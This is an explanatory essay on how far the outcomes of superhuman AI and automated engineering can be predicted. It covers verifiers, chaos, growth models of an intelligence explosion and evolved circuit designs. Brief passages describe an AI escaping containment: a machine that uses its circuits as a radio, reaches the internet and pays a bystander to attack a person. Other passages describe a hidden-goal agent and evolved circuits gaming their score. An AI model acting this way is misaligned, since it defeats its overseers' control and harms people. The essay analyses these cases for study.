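As the skill gap grows, the result gets easier to predict, but someone who can only treat every possible move as equally likely still has 4.9 bits of uncertainty about the next one.

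This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, partly because the question about the result is coarser. A question with two possible answers can't have more than one bit of uncertainty. A decent player would also predict the move better than an even guess. But even someone who could narrow the choice to three equally likely moves would have about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the move, twenty times the uncertainty about the result. Draws also reduce the difference a little, since a player who wins 98 games in 100 and draws the other two still scores 0.99, but the uncertainty about each result is then about 0.14 bits.

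### What outcome prediction needs in engineering

In engineering, meeting the specification corresponds to winning the game. A customer who orders an aircraft bracket from a superhuman designer can expect it to do so, without knowing whether it will look like a lattice, a bone or something new. Some real machine-made designs have baffled experts in this way.

Winning at chess only requires playing better than the opponent, but a bracket has to meet a fixed specification, which may be impossible. If a machine is better than every human engineer, people can expect its bracket to be at least as good as any human's, but they can expect it to meet the specification only if some possible bracket does.

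Even then, the prediction depends on four conditions: a known goal, a sound verifier, a bounded domain and a real advantage in skill.

If the driver in Yudkowsky's example secretly wants to rob his passenger, his skill and his knowledge of the city make it less likely that the passenger will reach the airport. So skill helps people predict the outcome only if they know the goal. If they don't, they may still be able to work out something about the means. In Arbital's example, an engineer who sees superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could guess that they carry electrical power efficiently without any idea what the power is for.

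Chess has a perfect verifier, because the rules determine whether a position is checkmate. Engineers often have to rely on simulations, which can be wrong. Suppose a machine generates 100,000 candidate brackets, of which 100 meet the specification. The simulation passes all 100, but it also passes 1% of the bad ones, which is another 999. Only about 9% of the brackets that pass meet the specification, even though the simulation is right 99% of the time. A machine that searches hard for designs that pass may also find ones that pass only because of the simulation's mistakes.

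Research on systems that check or change themselves also suggests that results can be predicted when the steps can't. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* studies small transformers (the type of neural network behind large language models) that reason without natural language. It includes a proof that they improve by checking their own reasoning if their checking errors stay within certain bounds. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposed that a program should be able to rewrite itself only if each change comes with a proof. People could then be sure of some of the program's properties without foreseeing any of the changes, but only those properties that somebody had thought to state.

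A domain is bounded if people know everything that can affect the result and everything about the result that matters to them. Tic-tac-toe is bounded if the players keep to the rules, and even a perfect player can't then beat a competent human. But the game takes place in a much more complicated world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a machine that uses its circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the human. A machine is cognitively uncontainable if people can't imagine all the strategies it might use. In the strong form, it knows facts that people don't, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it. For example, somebody in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but they couldn't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that it would work.

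Even so, if they trusted the designer, they could correctly predict that the house would get cooler. They would have no way to predict the electricity bill or what would happen if the refrigerant leaked.

People can easily misjudge how big an advantage a machine has. Arbital notes that a system might be unpredictable just because it searches among options that humans have difficulty handling, while being less competent than a human overall. Surprising people is therefore weak evidence that a machine is better than them. In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo was winning its match against the top professional Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, discussed how it seemed to win games that had looked evenly matched to people. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note saying that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated his post.

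### Yampolskiy's impossibility argument

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to prove Vinge's principle. He defined unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its ultimate goals. He argued by contradiction that superintelligent systems are unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

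The proof works only if "accurately" means getting practically every decision right. Someone who predicts nine decisions out of ten needn't be as smart as the machine. For example, a person of ordinary intelligence can predict that a superintelligence would leave a burning building. The proof also needs to rule out outside help. A person with a copy of the machine could run it to learn every decision in advance and then make the same decisions, but it would be odd to say that this had made them as smart as the machine.

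The proof also doesn't measure how unpredictable a superintelligence would be. Yampolskiy suggested measuring surprise by how much an observation changes the predictor's beliefs. He also offered a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the machine, but neither idea follows from the proof.

He also appealed to Rice's theorem, under which no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem has nothing to do with superior intelligence, and people can still prove things about a particular program. Yampolskiy himself cited work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on systems whose exact behaviour nobody can work out faster than by running them. They found that some of these systems become predictable when described without the small-scale details.

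Yampolskiy conceded most of what Yudkowsky wanted. He wrote that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between. He is more persuasive when he questions the conditions for predicting outcomes. He noted that in most real cases people may know the goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", and that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world, most of which have bad side effects. These difficulties are serious, but they come from vague and incomplete specifications, not from his proof.

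A different impossibility result is more rigorous and does not depend on intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that reads a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite, so any definite prediction it receives will be wrong. The machine could be as simple as a lamp that switches on if it is predicted to stay off. A predictor can avoid the problem by giving a probability instead of a definite answer. People sometimes also change their plans after reading a forecast, which makes some predictions about human affairs difficult whether or not any superhuman machine exists.

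### Chaos limits every forecaster

In some systems, tiny differences grow so fast that nobody can predict them for long, however intelligent they are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked through the example of a pinball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly off the centre of a disc. If *R* is the disc's radius, *b* is the distance by which the ball's line of travel misses the centre, and *θ* is the angle at which it strikes the surface, then

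*b* = *R* sin *θ*, so a small error *db* changes the angle by *dθ* = *db* / (*R* cos *θ*).

When the ball bounces, its direction changes by twice the angle, so two slightly different paths leave the disc in directions 2*dθ* apart. They travel at least the distance *L* to the next disc, where the gap between them is at least 2*L* *dθ*. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2*L*/*R*. For discs with a radius of 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, that is a factor of 5.

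After 12 bounces, the error is about 244 million times larger. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm, so if two paths start that far apart, one could hit the centre of a disc while the other misses it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting the path much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

More skill adds little to how far ahead a player can predict the ball's path. A player who could aim to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after about eight bounces, and a machine that aimed a thousand times more precisely would gain only about four more. Similarly, in Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", multiplying computing power enormously adds only a little performance.

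*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, uses statistics to argue for a related limit on prediction. It treats prediction as calculating how probable a hypothesis is, given some data. A machine might do this calculation faster and more accurately than people, but once the calculation is exactly right, any further improvement has to come from better data.

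AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the same reasoning to the weather, which nobody can predict in detail more than about ten days ahead. This prediction horizon is real, but it stays about ten days away as time passes, and it existed long before computers.

Good pinball players avoid chaos. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim for a ramp that returns it to them, keeping it away from the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable. City planners similarly try to keep traffic flowing smoothly. A superhuman AI engineer could do the same by designing things whose behaviour doesn't depend on tiny differences. So chaos doesn't make it much harder to predict that a bracket the AI designs will hold, but it may make the effects of the AI's inventions on markets or politics hard for anyone to foresee, including the AI.

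Unpredictability might also shrink the machine's advantage. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, claim that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones, because detailed prediction is impossible over long periods. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts saw some merit in the argument but wasn't convinced that people with simpler AI tools could keep up with a superintelligence. Chief executives might need other qualities, such as charisma, which would explain the Swedish data equally well.

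### What physical law allows

Nielsen had pointed out that people can learn some limits of future technology in advance from physics. The engineer K. Eric Drexler turned this into a method he called exploratory engineering. In a passage Hanson quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler described it as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than the consequences of what people do at a particular time. His model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had shown about a century earlier that rockets could leave the Earth.

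Tsiolkovsky's equation shows how this works. If a rocket expels its exhaust at speed *u*, and its mass falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ as it burns its propellant, its speed increases by

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

A single-stage rocket with exhaust at 4 km a second needs an *m*₀/*m*₁ of *e*², or about 7.4, to reach 8 km a second, roughly the speed of a low orbit. So propellant has to make up at least 86% of its launch mass, and more once you allow for gravity and air resistance. This is true whoever designs the rocket, and you can calculate it without knowing anything about the pumps or valves.

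Drexler applied the method to molecular nanotechnology. According to Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, people could have analysed this technology, though not built it, with the science of forty years earlier. He also proposed a general rule, quoted in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." If he is right, better designers should make some forecasts easier, because the closer engineers get to the best design physics allows, the more you can learn about their products by calculating that limit. Similarly, a chess result becomes more certain as the rating gap grows.

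The method depends on people having the right laws. Arbital's contributors, as Yampolskiy quotes them, argue that we know chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. But they also ask why we should be the first generation to have found the true laws of the universe, given how badly people in the 10th century would have done at imagining the 20th. The safest laws to rely on are probably the ones people have tested most thoroughly.

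Even with the right laws, it can be hard to tell whether a particular design is possible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked briefly into atomically precise manufacturing, the kind of nanotechnology Drexler had in mind. It found little consensus about whether it is feasible, how anyone would develop it, or when. Exploratory engineering in general has trouble predicting timing, because it deliberately leaves out what people will choose to do. Tsiolkovsky could use his equation to work out that a rocket could reach orbit, but not to predict who would pay for one.

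## What growth models predict when machines do the design work

Growth models cover timing, which exploratory engineering leaves out. They also test Good's assumption that each generation of machines would gain enough to keep an intelligence explosion going.

Let *A* stand for technological ability, and suppose that ability is what produces more ability. The simplest equation for this is

*dA*/*dt* = *c* *A*^(1+*e*)

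The left-hand side is the speed at which ability grows, and *c* sets the overall pace. Whether Good was right depends on the exponent *e*, because doubling *A* multiplies the speed of growth by 2^(1+*e*).

If *e* is 0, doubling ability exactly doubles the speed, so *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If *e* is below 0, *A* keeps rising but the percentage falls, because each improvement makes the next one relatively harder. If *e* is above 0, the percentage itself keeps rising. Starting from *A*₀, the solution is then

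*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ (1 − *e* *c* *A*₀^*e* *t*)^(−1/*e*)

The bracket shrinks to zero at the time *t*\* = 1/(*e* *c* *A*₀^*e*), and there *A* becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

If *A*₀ is 1 and *c* is 0.1 a year, *t*\* is 20 years when *e* is 0.5 and 100 years when *e* is 0.1.

| *e* | *A* at year 5 | *A* at year 10 | *A* at year 19 | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
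| −0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 | never |
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 8.2 | at year 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4 | 400 | at year 20 |

At year 5, ability in the last two rows differs by only about 6%. Someone who could measure ability to within 10% couldn't tell them apart, yet ability becomes infinite after another 15 years in one and another 95 in the other. So even if this equation were exactly right, people would find it very hard to predict a date with it.

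### What the infinity means

When *e* is 0.5, the equation gives a definite value of *A* for every moment before year 20. *A* is 400 at year 19 and 40,000 at year 19.9. These forecasts may be wrong, but they get no harder to calculate as year 20 approaches.

The equation stops applying at year 20, where its solution becomes infinite. The formula gives 4 for year 30, the same as for year 10, but the later value is meaningless because the solution ends at year 20. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. Like Vinge, he treats a singularity as a sign that a simple model needs to be replaced by a fuller one. Ability could still follow such a curve closely through many orders of magnitude before levelling off.

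A finite-time singularity in a growth model doesn't show that the world becomes unknowable, because a better equation might work both before and after the date of the singularity.

The argument that fast growth makes foresight fail is stronger if planners can see only as far ahead as the next doubling of *A*, perhaps because they can imagine what people will do with slightly better technology but not with much better technology. With *e* at 0.5, each doubling takes about 29% of the time left before *t*\*. At the start, planners can therefore see almost six years ahead. At year 19 they can see only about three and a half months ahead, because the next doubling arrives much sooner, even though they understand it as well as before.

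This loss is gradual and begins long before the singularity. It also depends on an assumption about planners that isn't in the equation. Because *A* is a single number, even a perfect forecast that it will reach 400 wouldn't show which machines people will have, just as a country's total income doesn't show what is in its shops.

### A doomsday in November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit such a curve to real data concerned people, not machines. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that the estimates fitted

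*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. This is the growth equation with *e* at about 1, and *N* becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The typical error of the fit was about 7%, and the uncertainty in the date was five and a half years either way.

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ because they can communicate, so a larger population can form larger coalitions against nature and improve everyone's chances. They also calculated that, using the data of their own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

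According to Time, von Foerster didn't really believe that people would multiply to infinity. But his formula did well for a surprisingly long time. Stuart Umpleby, who collects papers about the equation, lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date.

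The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures for the middle of each year. The 2026 figure is a projection.

| Year | Formula (billions) | United Nations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

*End of the world in 2026?* plots newer data against the curve and finds that population departed from it around 2000, but the growth rate had done so much earlier. The formula requires population growth to pass 2% a year in 1977 and keep accelerating. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Anyone watching only the total would have missed the change for about twenty years, because population was above the formula's prediction and took that long to fall below it.

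The formula fit almost two thousand years of data but failed over the next fifty because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed cutting the average family to just above two children, though they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Human affairs didn't become unpredictable, and population is now one of the easier things to forecast a few decades ahead.

Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) describes a model in which more people produce more inventions, which support more people. This loop weakened when population growth slowed, because extra wealth no longer turned into extra researchers at the old rate. Alexander suggests that AI might repair the loop by turning money directly into researchers.

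### Each round of improvement takes time

In the growth equation, any improvement instantly speeds up further improvement, but real engineers have to design, build and test a machine before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If ability *A* grows continuously according to *dA*/*dt* = *A*², starting from 1 and with time measured in years, it reaches infinity after one year. If each round of improvement instead takes a full year and adds *A*² to *A* at the end, ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite total.

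Ord proves that *A* can become infinite at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, however large the gains are. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed limit.

He illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years.

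But suppose that nobody can design, make and install new chips in less than a month. The first five doublings would then take just under four years, and after that speeds would double every month. That would be astonishing by today's standards, but it is still exponential growth, which is easy to extrapolate. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects any very rapid growth to stop short of a true singularity.

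Even without delays, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. One example is *dA*/*dt* = *A* log *A*, where the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. Ord thinks this could happen if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each of them benefited slightly from the work of the others. Kurzweil preferred the same equation because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

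Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", which ties software effectiveness to the logarithm of hardware, can lead to this equation too. If the growth rate of hardware rose in proportion to software effectiveness, hardware (*A*) would grow at a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, and software effectiveness would grow exponentially. The rule keeps growth from becoming infinite but allows rapid progress if machines design the hardware.

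### Why improvements might get harder

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not if ideas become harder to find or another bottleneck limits self-improvement.

Many economists describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA*/*dt* = *δ* *L*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

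Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* is above 0 if people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, this becomes the growth equation with *e* equal to −*β*, so progress is slower than exponential.

If AI systems do the research and *A* measures how efficiently they use computing power, doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can run. *L* is then proportional to *A*, so *e* becomes *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *e* is 0.2 and growth explodes. If *β* is 0.9 instead, *e* is −0.2 and growth slows down even though machines do all the research. Automating research makes an explosion possible, but whether it happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

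In most industries, new ideas get harder to find quite quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed ever more research effort. The philosopher David Thorstad made this central to *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He pointed out that keeping up Moore's law came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argued that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. In 1998, Hanson had raised a similar doubt about Vinge's timetable.

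These are good reasons to reject "unquestionably", but weaker reasons to expect no explosion, because the historical figures come from fields in which better products didn't create more researchers. Hanson himself thought growth could speed up enormously. His *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) compared the arrival of farming and of industry, and suggested that after another such change the world economy might double in anywhere from a week to a month. Like the population formula, this is a specific forecast about the period after a supposed break in history.

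### The slowest step

Suppose an engineering project takes 100 days, 90 of them spent on design and 10 on waiting for a test. If a machine makes the design work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 days. In general, if a machine speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If machines do 90% of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 5.3 times faster. However fast the machines get, the project can't go more than ten times faster, because the other ten days of work remain. Making it a hundred times faster would also require cutting at least nine of those ten days.

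This limits a single round of automation, and engineers with faster design tools would then try to speed up the tests. But some steps may stay slow for a long time. Concrete has to set, and a trial of whether a part lasts ten years can be hard to shorten. Engineering could therefore become superhuman while the pace of change depended mostly on mundane steps like these, which have nothing to do with intelligence.

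AI research has its own bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, data, and computing power for experiments and training. They also consider an AI system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which machines can improve. If both algorithms use equal resources at first, cutting the improvable one's use to zero only doubles the system's efficiency. This produces a "growth spurt" that stalls until somebody improves the other algorithm. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

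Another of their models separates narrow abilities from broad ones. Machines might improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and so speed up AI research, while improving only slowly at work that is harder to check. Progress could then be rapid in mathematics and software but slow elsewhere, and a forecaster would need a separate prediction for each field.

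### Looking for an explosion in economic data

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, so the model still gives a prediction for any date. This could happen if machines did all the work of producing goods while technology kept improving at a steady pace. The equation *dA*/*dt* = *A* log *A* is an example of Type I. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which could happen if machines also took over the production of ideas.

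Aghion and his co-authors also showed why neither explosion has to happen. If the economy needs some tasks that machines can't do, those tasks take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching explosion in economic growth. His tests depend on how easily information technology can replace other inputs to production and other consumer goods. If it can replace them easily, falling computer prices should lead firms to use machines in place of workers. The share of national income going to the owners of capital should then climb towards 100%, and productivity growth should accelerate. Consumers should also spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper.

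Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth in the United States wasn't accelerating, and cheaper information goods weren't taking over household budgets. Capital's share of income had risen, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that Nordhaus put any singularity many decades away.

His data come mostly from a time when computers helped researchers but didn't do their research, so they can't rule out a recent change. But more recent evidence from ordinary firms points the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. An explosion that began inside AI companies might take a while to show up in such surveys.

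### Whether the loop has started

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to make better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The software loop could run fastest because it requires no physical construction. The chip production loop would take longest to start, but it could add computing power when software ideas ran out.

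Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, estimated how far the software loop alone might go once AI fully automated AI research. In their judgement, informed by a model, there was about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the software loop is already strong enough to keep itself accelerating. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one number. Two of their estimates come from past data:

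- AI companies' research effort and the efficiency of their algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year, so a 1% rise in effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency.
- Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises the index by about 6.5 points.

If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point. So 15% per point is the threshold above which each improvement triggers a larger one, as in the chain reaction that Yudkowsky described. Below it, the improvements get smaller each time.

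To estimate how much each point raises productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. At that rate, one extra point leads to a further gain of about 0.56 of a point, then about 0.32, and so on. These further gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 1.3 points.

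They concluded that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The first part of that conclusion is fragile. One estimate they list has algorithms becoming ten times more efficient each year, not three times, and putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. If engineers had become only twice as productive, the 9% figure would fall to about 4%, below either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. Nobody outside the companies has good enough data to settle this.

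The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a smaller example of how much work the improvements take. Its contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reported that METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, put the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions by then.

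On 28 September 2026 a large group of researchers published a more urgent assessment. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their case. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of AI systems that do the same work. The group thinks this could compress years of progress into months or less. It also thinks preliminary evidence suggests that AI that speeds up AI research could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

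The group doesn't treat this as certain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report drawing on Axios, relays their warning that hardware limits, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Their view is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who measured the loop while people still did much of the research. Millions of extra researchers would make less difference if many had to wait for the same experiments. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after machines took over research.

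Two of the researchers explained in a note for METR (2026) that they care about self-improving AI because they want to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and they see a possible explosion as a reason to build better forecasting models. People's responses to an explosion may be the hardest thing to include in such models. GovAI's summary proposes a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, among other measures. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Population left von Foerster's curve because of millions of private decisions about family size, and decisions about AI could similarly bend its growth curve.

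## Machine-made designs that beat human ones, case by case

Good's argument and the growth models built on it assume that machines can improve on human engineers' designs. Machines have done this in some narrow fields since the 1990s, usually by the same procedure.

### Search with a verifier

People turn the specification into a score that a computer can calculate. A program proposes many designs, and the verifier scores each one. The program keeps the best designs, makes small changes to them, sometimes combines parts of two, and sends the new versions back to the verifier. It may repeat this for thousands of rounds. When the changes are random, engineers call the method an evolutionary algorithm. When small changes to a design alter its score smoothly, the program can instead calculate which change would raise the score fastest.

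Neither the program nor the people need to understand the design. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) listed three conditions for this kind of search to succeed: an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. The first is easy to meet. By their count, there are about 2.6 million ways to arrange one laser, two light detectors and five mirrors or beam splitters, and more than a billion ways if there are eight mirrors or beam splitters. The other two conditions are harder to meet, and they rule out Vinge's Mongo Projects, whose customers can't say exactly what they want.

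To judge each case, it helps to know who set the goal, how the result was checked, how much better it was than human work, whether experts could explain it, and whether it held up outside the test conditions.

### NASA's antenna and Thompson's circuit

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, with antennas that a program had designed. Lohn, Hornby and Linden describe the design process in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The mission's requirements included good reception over a wide angle. The team wrote two evolutionary algorithms, one that built up an antenna from a branching set of instructions and one that adjusted a list of numbers describing its shape. They built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed the one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand, according to Hornby, Lohn and Linden.

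Then the satellites' planned orbit changed, and the requirements changed with it. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the scores. Within a month they had two new designs and had built and tested prototypes. One of these designs flew, and as far as Lohn and colleagues knew, it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The antenna looked like a bent paper clip, and nobody could have explained each bend. But engineers know the equations that govern antennas, and they could measure the prototypes on the ground, so they had good reason to expect the antenna to work in orbit. The first designs became unsuitable because people changed the plan.

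Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, produced a much stranger design in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small cells a computer can connect in different ways by loading new settings. His program could use 100 of the cells, whose settings took up 1,800 bits, allowing 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible circuits (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*).

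The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long, so many people thought the task was impossible. He played each candidate five bursts of each tone and gave it a score proportional to

| *k*₁ Σ *V*(1 kHz) − *k*₂ Σ *V*(10 kHz) |

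where each *V* is the circuit's output voltage added up over one burst. A circuit scores well if its output is high for one tone and low for the other, whichever way round. Thompson had to set the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero, because with both constants at 1 the search got stuck on such useless circuits. An earlier method of scoring, which only recorded whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed altogether.

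Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip, so simulation errors could not affect the results. The program started with 50 random circuits and took two to three weeks, mostly spent on tests of about five seconds each. After around 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit got worse if Thompson froze them. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had intended the cells to act as logic gates, but the circuit used them as analogue amplifiers. Circuits from earlier generations produced signals that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". He thought a human would have needed much more silicon for the same job, but granted that a genius might prove him wrong.

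Researchers who later studied the circuit couldn't reproduce its behaviour in a simulation or by building it from separate components, and they never fully worked out how it measured time. Even so, they showed that the input signal reset it to a fixed state in every cycle, which made a sudden failure after months of good service very unlikely.

The circuit worked across the whole temperature range the chip had been exposed to during the search, which spanned about 10°C and was centred on 31°C. It began to make mistakes at 43°C, which Thompson reached by putting a 60-watt bulb near the chip. It also made mistakes at 23.5°C, less than 3°C below the range, after he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. It also did worse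 on other chips of the same model.

Similar trouble appeared elsewhere. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits evolved to switch on and off at a chosen frequency. They too depended on the temperature and on the individual piece of silicon. They also met the score in a way nobody had wanted, by oscillating at a multiple of the chosen frequency that looked like the right one to the measuring equipment. (A wheel on film can seem to turn slowly for the same reason.)

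Thompson's remedy was to test each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He wasn't certain that this would work, since no set of tests could include every combination of conditions. A NASA simulation gave some support for the general approach. According to Tech Briefs, a logic gate that a program had evolved at 27°C deteriorated at 180°C, but a new search at 180°C nearly restored it.

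### Radio-frequency chips

Radio-frequency chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. At such high frequencies, the shape of every piece of metal on the chip affects the signal, so human designers usually start from a few familiar shapes and adjust them. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead used inverse design, in which an engineer states how the chip should treat signals and a program looks for a pattern of metal that does it.

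Simulating each pattern in full would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict how a pattern would affect a signal and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for patterns with good predicted scores. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024) reports that this takes minutes per design. People can spend weeks on similar work.

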